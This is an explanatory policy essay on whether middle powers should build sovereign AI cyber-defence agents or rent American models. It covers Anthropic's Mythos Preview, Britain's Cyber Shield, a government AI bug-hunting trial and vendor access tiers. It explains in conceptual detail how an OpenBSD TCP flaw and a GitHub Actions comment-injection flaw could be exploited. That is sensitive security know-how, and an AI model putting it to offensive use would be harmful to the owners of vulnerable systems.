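# Should middle powers build sovereign AI cyber-defence agents or rely on allied vendors?

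## What a defensive AI agent is and what "sovereign" can mean

A defensive agent is an AI system that plans and carries out cyber-defence work with software tools. It may search programs for flaws, watch a network for intruders or apply fixes. During 2026 such agents became better than nearly all human specialists at finding flaws. The strongest run on frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), which a few American companies own. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union therefore have to decide how much of this defence to own and how much to buy. People usually call defence that a government owns "sovereign", but they use the word for anything from a favourable contract to a model trained from scratch at home.

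### How an agent gets from a flaw to a fix

Security teams have for years used automated playbooks, fixed procedures that start when a known alarm goes off. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a research survey, contrasts these with agents built on large language models, which gather evidence, make a plan, call tools and revise the plan over many steps. The ambition to build defensive agents is older than large language models. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes defence-funded work on agents that learn to protect networks by trial and reward. It also describes a 2024 agreement between British, American and Canadian defence research bodies to advance AI for cybersecurity.

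A case from early 2026 covers everything from finding a flaw to fixing it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the American company Anthropic used its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls. They were looking for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) that the software's maker does not yet know about. They put the program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection and gave the model a short instruction that amounted to "find a security hole". The model ranked files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain a bug. Many copies then worked in parallel, each reading the code in one file, guessing at a weakness and running the program to test the guess.

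One copy found a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol computers use to confirm that data has arrived. A receiver can report that it has bytes 1–10 and 15–20, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps, here 11–14. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but never checked the start. It also judged whether position a came before position b by testing whether a − b was negative as a signed 32-bit number, which works only while the two lie within 2^31 of each other. An attacker who set the start of the range about 2^31 away could make it count as both below the gap and above the highest confirmed byte. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crash. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way repeatedly.

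Running the program confirmed the flaw. Under the team's procedure, a fresh copy of the model then reads the bug report and judges whether the problem is real and worth attention. Human specialists check the most severe findings before the team reports them to the people who maintain the software. OpenBSD published its fix on 25 March 2026. Programmer Simon Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) traces the fix to one short added check on where the range starts. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total.

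A patch protects only the machines on which somebody installs it, so Nicholas Carlini was a little too generous when he said in Anthropic's launch video that users were no longer exposed because maintainers had deployed their patches. Anthropic (2026) makes the same caveat on its public dashboard of AI-found flaws. By 2 November 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Anthropic and the security firms it hired had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, who had released fixes for 629, or about one in eight of those reported. Some of that gap is delay, since patches take time, but Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report.

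### The layers a state can own or rent

In the OpenBSD case, Anthropic supplied the model, OpenBSD's maintainers wrote the patch, and anyone running an OpenBSD machine had to install it. A state that wants the same service for its hospitals and ministries needs six things: chips and data centres, a model, a harness, threat data, operating staff, and legal authority to act on a network. It can provide some of these itself and rent others.

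Chips and data centres are the physical layer. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), by the London think tank Chatham House, is the widest survey of national strategies here. It notes that the British government's AI plan sorts computing power into three tiers: publicly owned or allocated, privately owned but in the UK, and abroad through partners. Storing data at home doesn't necessarily keep it from foreign governments, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data even if it is stored in other countries.

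The model is a very large set of trained parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access over a network, so it can also cut off that access. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Chatham House rates reliance on foreign open models as significantly better for middle powers than reliance on closed ones, though still a form of dependence.

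A model alone only produces text. A harness is the software that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory, permissions and limits. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one. Early trials with older models had overwhelmed Firefox engineers with false alarms, so their new harness made the model write and run a test case for each suspected bug, which eliminated most of the speculative reports. They started with Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary commercial model, and switched to Mythos Preview when they got access. A single Firefox release then fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla says swapping models is trivial once everything else is in place.

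So a user can own the harness and rent the model. But Mozilla's engineers still had to build a pipeline for choosing where to look, removing duplicates and getting fixes out, and they found that it had to fit their own code. A national agency would have to fit such pipelines to software it did not write and organisations it does not run.

Threat data covers records of past intrusions, lists of known flaws, and logs from the networks under protection. *Sovereign AI* (2025), an academic model of how a state might plan for AI independence, sets a standard of exclusive domestic control over collecting, storing and using data of any kind. That standard seems wrong for cyber defence, because the most useful data may be a warning from another country's agency.

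A defensive agent still needs operating staff, which is easy to forget because the agent is supposed to replace them. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and Anthropic engaged six outside security firms to check its findings.

Legal authority is the right to act on somebody's network. Anthropic could tell OpenBSD's maintainers about the flaw, but it had no right to log in to strangers' servers and repair them. The problem gets harder when an agent works on live systems. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a finding by Knack and Burke that autonomous agents can contain threats quickly, but that irreversible actions need explicit authorisation, auditable logs and clear rules for escalation. A law or contract has to allow an agent to disconnect a hospital server, for example. No foreign vendor can sell a government that permission, so even the most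 dependent state holds this layer itself.

### What "sovereign" means for a defence system

Sovereign AI is loosely defined. Chatham House defines it as a country's ability to shape, build and use AI in ways that serve its national interests, which a well-negotiated supply contract could arguably provide. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) requires "sufficient operational autonomy" over data, computing, model adaptation and safety controls, and treats sovereignty as a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers.

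A sovereign capability here means one that a state can keep running and change without another state's permission. Cyber defence needs this standard because a state may need its defences most at a time of political strain. A state can have this control over some layers of a system but not others. It may also be able to keep a system running but have limited power to change it. For example, a government that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it indefinitely and adapt it, but cannot make the foreign developer publish a better one next year.

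Officials already grade dependence in this way when they buy cloud services. The European Commission (2026) scores providers on 48 criteria in eight categories, including legal jurisdiction, operations and supply chain. It rates a service at level 0, "No Sovereignty", if non-EU parties have exclusive control of it. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are data sovereignty, technological autonomy and full sovereignty.

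### Who counts as a middle power

A middle power is a state, or a bloc such as the EU, with real economic and diplomatic weight but no frontier AI industry on the scale of the United States or China. This is a working definition that political scientists would dispute. Higgott (2026) traces the term to nineteenth-century Europe, where it meant the countries between the great powers. Much of the Cold War literature defined middle powers by size, power, population and location. Higgott, Cooper and Nossal instead proposed defining them by behaviour, as states that solved problems through coalitions and institutions. That definition fitted Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries well. The label now also covers India, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and others that deal with Washington and Beijing issue by issue. Higgott half-seriously suggests including only states that nominate themselves.

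The dispute matters in practice because India and Australia could judge the same contract with an American AI company very differently. *Acting together?*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts India, which resists close ties to any bloc, with Australia, whose security depends on its American alliance.

The EU is not a state, and such lists also include its members individually. Chatham House lists it alongside sixteen countries, including France, Germany, Spain and Sweden. This involves some double counting, but leaving the EU out would be worse because it pays for shared computing centres, regulates AI models, grades cloud suppliers, and has held its own talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos.

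### Five options

The options differ mainly in who controls the model, and they run here from most to least dependent.

| Option | What the state holds | What stays in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor service | Legal authority; its own network logs, which it shares with the vendor | Data centres and chips, model, harness, most threat data and operating staff |
| Foreign model inside a national harness | Harness, staff, threat data, legal authority | The model and usually the computers that run it |
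| Open-weight model hosted at home | All of the above, plus a copy of the model and the data centre | Chip supply; the training of any successor model |
| Model trained jointly with other states | A share in the model and a say in its successors; its own harness, data and staff | Chip supply; partners' consent to changes in the shared model |
| Model trained nationally | Every layer except the chips | Chip supply |

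Chips appear in every row of the right-hand column. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, cites South Korea, whose national model project runs on chips from the American company Nvidia, leased through Korean cloud providers. Gupta concludes from cases like this that every available choice leaves a middle power somewhat dependent. That is right, but the degree of dependence varies more than Gupta allows. Chips already installed in a domestic data centre keep working if the supplier stops selling, while the provider of a closed foreign model can cut off access immediately.

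Joint training is the least developed option. Chatham House calls proposals for a shared AI model aspirational. These would follow the example of Airbus, which European countries formed to compete with the dominant aircraft makers.

A state can choose more than one row. It could buy the best foreign service and keep a weaker open-weight model at home as a fallback in case that service is cut off. Countries also benefit from using different models from one another. If twenty governments rely on one model, a single flaw or outage can disable all twenty defences at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

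### Why the question became urgent in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks 181 times, while the earlier Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. By early June, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the American government and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos and the EU had an offer, while most other governments had neither. OpenAI had also restricted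 its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and offered trusted access, a scheme in which a developer opens a restricted model only to vetted users. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October let security teams apply for three tiers of access. But a developer's consent is not always enough. Also in June, Washington applied an export control, a legal rule that requires a government licence to supply a technology to foreigners.

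### Build, buy or coordinate

South Korea's government is the clearest advocate of building. It announced $75 billion for sovereign AI in June 2025, and Chatham House reports that the government's lead strategist wants "full-stack" control, with no critical part in foreign hands. The Bennett School (2026), at Cambridge, groups British and EU strategy with South Korea's and calls total self-reliance an illusion. This grouping overstates Britain's ambition, since the British government's plan includes foreign computing as one of its three tiers.

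The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest towards buying from an ally, trading capital and energy for American data centres and access to advanced models. Chatham House considers this rational for some states, and calls it a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access.

Mark Carney (2026), Canada's prime minister, urged middle powers at Davos in January to work together against great-power rivalry. He was speaking about world order in general, but Chatham House applies the idea to cyber defence and proposes shared threat information, joint response teams and collective bargaining with the AI companies. It also warns that the link between building AI infrastructure and cyber defence is weak. The Lowy Institute commentary expresses doubt that such different states can act together for long, and the Atlantic Council's *Don’t fall for the middle-power mirage* calls middle-power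 multilateralism an aspiration.

Many people favour a mixture of domestic and foreign AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) argues that European nations, Britain and Japan do not need their own ChatGPT and should back open-source AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against both pursuing self-sufficiency and cutting valuable partnerships. Japan already takes roughly this approach. It rents American computing and frontier models, and pays for its own Japanese-language models for government services.

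## What a national defensive agent does and where it breaks down

Britain's Cyber Shield is a plan to run defensive agents across government networks and critical infrastructure. It is a useful case because officials have published a list of the agents' required capabilities and the results of an early trial. The trial found flaws quickly and cheaply, but repairing flaws is much slower, and a better model, whether British or American, helps with only part of that work.

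### From a speech to a programme

The idea became public about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), told a Glasgow conference on 22 April that commercial AI security tools were valuable for the wider economy, but that buying them off the shelf would not protect the most important state systems. He asked the frontier AI companies to develop a national system jointly with the government, which would provide classified threat intelligence while the companies provided engineers and speed.

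On 27 May Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said the agency had drawn up a blueprint for AI-driven cyber defence. The full lecture, published in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), has one sentence on the plan and gives no date for it. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* adds that the system would cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance and be operational within five years.

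The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, published a fuller plan with the government's science department on 7 July. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC called it "a national scale, sovereign defense capability" and gave no timetable. The NCSC invited universities, infrastructure operators, security companies and frontier laboratories to help design it.

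In late October the UK government put £130 million into AI cyber defence (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). At the launch of the NCSC's Annual Review on 3 November, the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned that Britain would probably face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028 (Burrows, 2026, *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*). The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". If GCHQ needs its full five years, Cyber Shield will be ready in 2031, three years after the date in Horne's warning.

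### Red agents, blue agents and six functions

Large organisations often employ a red team to find weaknesses by attacking their systems, and a blue team to defend those systems. Cyber Shield would give both jobs to paired agents. For example, a red agent might discover that a hospital's login page accepts forged credentials, and a blue agent would then fix the flaw or watch for anyone using it. teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence* reports that organisations could deploy standardised agents, which would spare each hospital or water company from building its own.

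SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) lists the plan's six functions, and Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) describes them in the most detail.

| Function | What the agents would have to do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and explainable AI | Make safe changes to live systems, at scale, in ways their users can understand | Unproven on live national systems |
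| Federated agents | Belong to separate organisations but cooperate securely in national operations | Planned |
| Vulnerability discovery and mitigation | Find flaws and deal with them faster than people can | Discovery works with human checking; fully autonomous repair does not exist |
| Coordinated detection and response | Share what one agent learns so that others can detect and contain the same threat | Detection is possible now; automated containment is further off |
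| National-level scanning | Scan important internet addresses and work out how exposed the country is | Exists in some form |
| National-level mitigation | Take protective steps across the country at once, such as blocking malicious domains | Planned as an automated system |

The NCSC acknowledges that some of these functions need significant research advances. Scanning is the furthest along, and the NCSC already does it on a large scale, according to The Stack's *GCHQ teases blueprint for agentic AI national cyber defense*. CPO Magazine expects the project to begin with finding flaws and detecting threats, which current agents can do, and describes automatic containment of breaches as a much longer-term goal.

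The first function in the table is probably the hardest, and several others depend on it. An agent that only scans can be wrong fairly often, because a person can discard the bad reports, but one that changes settings on a live network has to be right nearly every time, and people have to be able to work out afterwards why it acted.

### Who controls an agent on a private network

Private companies own much of Britain's critical infrastructure, so the government can't simply install agents on it. In most accounts of the July plan, the owner stays in charge. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes agents that work under their owners' control and authority, inside and outside government. Futurescot, a Scottish technology news site, describes agents that each organisation controls and that cooperate through shared "trust infrastructure".

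Computer Weekly words this differently, saying that agents could run national operations on behalf of the UK *or* under the control of individual organisations, and that government bodies or regulators, as well as owners, might set the agents' limits.

Who controls the agents could matter a great deal in an emergency. Suppose an agent at one electricity company catches an intruder in control software that every other company also uses. If owners control their agents, the NCSC can warn the other companies and ask them to disconnect the software. If the agents can act on behalf of the UK, the NCSC might be able to disconnect it without asking. Most accounts describe owner control, so that is probably the right reading, but it slows the response. An agent that spots an intruder in seconds can't respond at "machine speed" if it has to wait until Monday for a manager's approval. Owners could reduce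 the delay by approving minor actions in advance, such as isolating a single laptop, while still requiring a human decision for anything that interrupts a service.

### A sovereign programme that uses foreign laboratories

Cyber Shield is supposed to be sovereign, but its designers plan to work with the frontier laboratories, which are mostly American. Keast-Butler said in the May lecture that shutting out foreign technology does not work, and that sovereignty "doesn't have to mean 'made in the UK'", provided the country manages its supply chains, dependencies and data carefully. Stan quotes a minister who, in October, also objected only to complete reliance on foreign technology: "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

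This is a looser standard than being able to run and change a system without another state's permission. Under the July plan, British organisations would hold the legal authority, the network data and much of the operating staff, and they could also own the harness. But if the model comes from an American company and runs on that company's computers, Britain does not control the model. Keast-Butler stressed "assured access to your data" and knowing whom one is trusting, but did not mention assured access to models. A country that kept all its data at home could still lose its defensive agents as soon as a supplier withdrew the model they run on.

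Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wants Britain to be a case study for other countries. Other middle powers could copy the division of labour between agents, owners and government, but they would find it harder to copy Britain's relationship with the AI laboratories, since its AI Security Institute had access to Mythos when most governments did not.

### The trial: 407 findings for £13,000

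Before the NCSC published its plan, the government had tried frontier models on its own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from June 2026, describes the experiment. The centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, ran weekly in-person hackathons for a month with nine government organisations. Participants used AI to search the code that departments publish. Each team had access to models and could build its own tools.

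One team built a chain of six agents for triage, validation, auditing, tracing, judging and summarising. Each agent read and challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, the chain lowered the severity of a finding after establishing that there was a backup mechanism. A person still checked every line and decided what to pass on.

Another team began with ordinary scanners, which look for things like passwords left in code and known risky patterns, to produce a ranked list of leads. A model then read the source code against public catalogues of common weaknesses, and further agents tried to join separate findings into a route an attacker could follow. This is a sensible use of a model, since two minor flaws can be serious in combination and a scanner normally reports them separately. A final stage checked whether each finding was viable.

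A third group audited hundreds of services and wrote what it learned into five "Claude Skills", reusable instructions for Anthropic's models, so that different people could run the same audit on any code.

The participants made 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could let an attacker bypass a login, expose data or run code remotely. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

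One of the critical flaws was in the automation around a key digital service. The department kept its code on GitHub, a website for sharing and editing software, and used GitHub Actions, which runs scripts automatically in response to events such as a proposed change to the code. GitHub normally restricts what a stranger's proposal can trigger, but this script started when somebody commented on a proposal, so those restrictions did not apply. The script then copied text from the comment into its deployment settings and could run commands hidden in that text. Anyone able to post a comment could therefore run code on the machine running the script, and might have been able to steal the access tokens stored there. An attacker could have used those tokens to approve malicious changes or make a stranger a trusted contributor.

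The trial cost £13,000 in tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. That is about £32 per finding, which is cheap, though it leaves out staff salaries. Departments already knew about some of the 407 findings and had protections in place against them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre did not report the number of critical flaws or false alarms, or how a human team would have done on the same code. The trial is therefore good evidence that agents can find serious flaws in real government software, but weak evidence about how much better they are than the alternatives.

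The centre concluded that the structure around the model, or harness, mattered more than the model. It found that, with good design, many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code comparably well, which fits research by the AI Security Institute. If that is right, a middle power could get much of the benefit by building a good harness and using whatever model it can get, including an open-weight one.

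This claim warrants caution for two reasons. The published account omits which models each team used and how they scored, so outsiders can't check how close "comparably" is. The claim is also about scanning, which is a different task from turning a flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview did far better than its predecessor at the second task with the same Firefox flaws, so a red agent that has to prove a weakness is exploitable might need the stronger model.

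Using public code also made the trial easier, because the code had already gone through extensive checks before publication and departments could send it to the model providers with little further review. The second phase will extend to closed-source systems. A department that wants a foreign model to examine private code has to put that code, and any flaws the model finds in it, on a foreign company's computers. Running an open-weight model domestically would avoid this, and the trial's finding about near-frontier models suggests that the loss in quality may be tolerable. The second phase would be a good place to test that, since the centre already plans to add more models.

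### Why attackers can use agents more freely

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doesn't expect defenders simply to match attackers agent for agent. Dave Chismon's September 2026 post for the NCSC, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker needs to know whether an exploit exists for some flaw, or how to avoid detection, and an agent can work on either problem without asking anyone's permission.

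Before updating a hospital server, a defender has to find out who is responsible for it, which other systems rely on it, when it can go offline and who will take the blame if it doesn't come back. A model can help gather some of these answers, but it can't settle a disagreement between the security team and the surgeons about when to take the server offline.

Mistakes also matter more for a defending agent than for an attacking one, so an error rate that would be excellent in an attacking agent could make a defending agent unusable. An attacking agent can fail 99 times in 100 and lose little except computing time, but a defending agent that gets one repair in 100 wrong may take down a working service. At the November launch, Horne listed some of the physical processes that depend on software, including electricity switching, sluice gates, dams and refrigeration. An agent that misjudges a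 sluice gate could cause the same damage as an attack.

Defenders do have some advantages. They can read their own source code, as the British teams did, and test a change on a copy of a system before applying it to the real one. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, people had similar fears in the 2000s about tools that automated hacking, such as Metasploit. Attackers used those tools, but so did serious defenders, and the tools became a normal part of security testing. The commentary predicts that AI will follow the same course after a period in which some organisations are exposed before they can respond.

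That seems right about discovery, but it is less reassuring about repair, because cheaper testing tools have never sped up approval to restart a server. How much this matters depends on how long systems stay exposed. The NCSC said in July that it had not yet seen attacks that autonomously carried out every stage of an intrusion on real systems, so defenders had some time, but it clearly expects such attacks to come.

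### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, but that figure excludes candidate flaws that were never reported to them. By early November, there was one fix for every 60 candidates on Anthropic's dashboard, though not every candidate is a real flaw. People were falling behind the models both in checking candidates and in repairing reported flaws.

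The British trial did better, at least on critical weaknesses, all of which departments had repaired by the time the results came out. This is probably because departments were searching their own code with their own staff in the room, and they already had procedures for deciding what to patch first. Anthropic was sending reports to other people's projects, some of which may have very few maintainers. Mozilla, like the departments, had the advantage of working on its own code when it repaired Firefox.

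Even so, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre regarded the work of repair as unfinished. Its teams found that agents generated candidate flaws far faster than humans could validate them, and that when filtering was weak, the extra work fell to security staff who were already stretched. Each real flaw then had to go through the usual process of writing, reviewing and releasing a patch, where the centre thinks AI also shows promise. It does not say how many of the less serious findings departments have fixed.

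Kevin Marriott of the security training company Immersive raised this problem in Computer Weekly when the NCSC published its July plan. He asked whether anyone would act on the results of a large-scale scanner or whether they would "simply disappear into the abyss". The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which AI reveals flaws faster than most organisations can repair them. Something like this happened in October, when a few researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Burrows reports that governments and companies had to work on urgent updates.

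Whether a government trained its own model or signed a generous contract with an American vendor, it would soon have more known flaws than its departments could fix. To reduce this backlog, it would need more people to check reports, systems for testing patches, and support for the maintainers of the open-source software it relies on. It can pay for all of that at home without owning a frontier model. The token costs of searching code are small by comparison, and £130 million would cover the June trial's bill 10,000 times over. Agents that watch live networks all day would cost more, and Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio doubts that public bodies and infrastructure operators could sustain the investment.

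### Old systems, unknown machines and weak passwords

Other practitioners welcomed Cyber Shield but doubted that British organisations were ready for it. Adjei mainly objects that most of the organisations that matter still depend on old infrastructure and slow patching, so their defence "won't operate at true machine speed in practice". Agents also need good data and reliable records of who may access what, and Adjei argues that AI could amplify existing weaknesses if these are missing.

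Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at the security company CybaVerse, thinks the plan addresses the wrong threat. The organisations Jepson's team tests commonly have weak passwords, badly enforced multi-factor authentication (the extra code or device needed to log in), misconfigured systems and poor monitoring. Jepson says breaches today typically result from these basic failures rather than from sophisticated AI-driven attacks.

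Both critics work for companies that sell security services, but the NCSC agrees with much of what they say. Alongside Cyber Shield, it advised organisations to patch quickly, reduce their reliance on old systems and adopt technology that is secure by design. On the same day, ministers launched a voluntary pledge with 60 founding signatories. Companies that sign agree to make cyber security a board responsibility, sign up for the NCSC's early warnings and require basic security standards from their suppliers.

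In reply to the critics, SecurityWeek says that weak passwords and missing patches are current problems with known solutions, even if organisations have not applied them, whereas Cyber Shield is for future attacks that nobody yet knows how to stop. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ takes a middle position, saying that preventable weaknesses undermine any advanced defence but that security teams can't wait for AI attacks to mature before adapting.

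The reply is weaker than it looks because future attacks may resemble current ones. The NCSC's Annual Review judged that states and criminals were more likely to use AI to improve and scale up existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities. Existing tactics include guessing weak passwords and exploiting old flaws. If AI lets criminals try them on every organisation in the country at once, the basics will matter more.

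Jepson is too pessimistic about what an agent can notice. Jepson says many breaches come from failures of process or configuration that an agent would not flag. But the GitHub flaw in the government trial was largely a configuration failure in some old automation, and the AI search found it. An agent with access to an organisation's settings could presumably also find accounts that lack multi-factor authentication. It is less certain that anyone would then fix them. Two weeks after the Annual Review, Kelly (2026), in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, reported that a House of Lords committee had criticised the government's preparations and that MPs thought the country was not ready for future threats.

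An agent has more trouble with machines that nobody has recorded. Jepson argues that national automation can only be as good as each organisation's knowledge of its own systems. National scanning could find a forgotten server that faces the internet but would miss one inside a private network, and a blue agent can't protect a machine its owner doesn't know about.

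## How access to American models is granted, delayed and withdrawn

The teams in the British trial rented their models and paid by the token, so they could start work without training a model or buying chips. That convenience is a large part of the case for relying on an American vendor. But a foreign government needs the vendor's agreement to rent a restricted model and, since spring 2026, the US government's as well. In June, the US government withdrew its agreement for Anthropic's two strongest models and took 18 days to restore it fully.

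### What a customer of an American vendor gets

Favoured customers get the best models early. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for sharing Mythos Preview, began with about 50 members. Anthropic reports that within two months they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. A country that waits for an open-weight model of the same quality leaves flaws like these in place for longer, and attackers can download that model as soon as the country can.

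Customers also get help from the model's developer. Anthropic gives trusted security teams that ask for them the flaw-finding tools it built for its partners, and the partners share methods with one another. A government that builds its own harness has to learn much of this by trial and error.

Threat data may be the hardest part to replace. A security company with customers in fifty countries can see a new attack on a bank in one and block it in the others, whereas a national agency mostly sees its own country's networks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how models could speed this up. When researchers report a flaw, firms that check software components would stop the vulnerable version from spreading. Monitoring firms would look for attackers already exploiting the flaw, and network firms such as Cisco would block likely attacks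 until a fix was ready. OpenAI supports this with praise from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk but gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much the models add to what these firms did before.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic chooses Glasswing's members. It looks for organisations whose software many others depend on, and members must also meet its security requirements. It estimates that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous model, but it favours big software companies, many of which are American. Singapore's water company, for example, would struggle to qualify because the country has only about six million people.

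In April Anthropic named only 12 members. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the unnamed ones included the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to the model, Mythos Preview, through the AI Security Institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only non-American government body to get the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

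Most other governments could only ask for access. India's finance minister called an emergency meeting of banking and cyber officials on 23 April, and Germany's central bank publicly called for European access. The think tank ORF Middle East, which recounts both episodes, points out that none of these institutions could compel a private American company to give them access.

When members of Singapore's parliament asked about Mythos on 5 May, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, replied that the government had no access to the model, could not test it and knew of no local bank that had it (digital ministry, MDDI, 2026). He was fairly relaxed about this, saying that GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and was easier to get, that open models would probably catch up within months, and that Singapore was developing some tools itself to avoid depending on any one outsider.

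On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. On 10 June the telecoms company BT became the first British firm to join publicly, according to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026).

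Most of the middle powers in this debate therefore had at least one organisation in the scheme by mid-June. But membership belongs to the organisation, not to its government. BT's membership lets it examine the software it depends on, which is useful to its British customers, but does not give the British government a model to run Cyber Shield's agents.

### What trusted access allows

After granting a user access, a vendor still decides what the model will do for that user. OpenAI's trusted access scheme has three levels, which the company illustrates with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

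| Access level | Intended work | What happens in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ordinary access | General and software work | Refuses to write an attack that uses the flaw, and offers a scanner instead |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Writes the attack for testing, but will not run it against a live server |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised red-teaming and penetration testing | Runs the attack against a live target and collects the output |

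OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security tasks. The model is not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so a vetted user mostly gains permission, which OpenAI could presumably withdraw without changing the model.

In a programme like Cyber Shield, a blue agent that reviews code and checks patches could run on the middle level, but a red agent that has to prove a hospital's login page is exploitable would probably need the top one. OpenAI opened that level in May only as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. It also comes with stronger identity checks, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse, so a national cyber agency using it would let an American company see which systems it was testing and why.

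RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that some security researchers are unsure what kind of access they have received or how much it allows them to do. It asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and how anyone refused a tier can appeal. A government could reasonably ask the same questions before building a national service that depends on tiers it does not control.

### The EU's wait and Britain's missed model

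The EU's access to American models depended heavily on the vendor. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to European defenders in May, while Anthropic kept Mythos restricted, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026). In June, Anthropic promised the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. ENISA got it only in September, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

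The American export control was in force for less than three weeks of those three months, so most of the wait had some other cause, perhaps Anthropic's terms, the EU's terms, or continued caution in Washington. The delay probably did less practical harm than the headlines suggested, because ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models. These included GPT-6 Astra, according to an EU spokesman in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

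Even Britain's favoured position proved insecure. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious", arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

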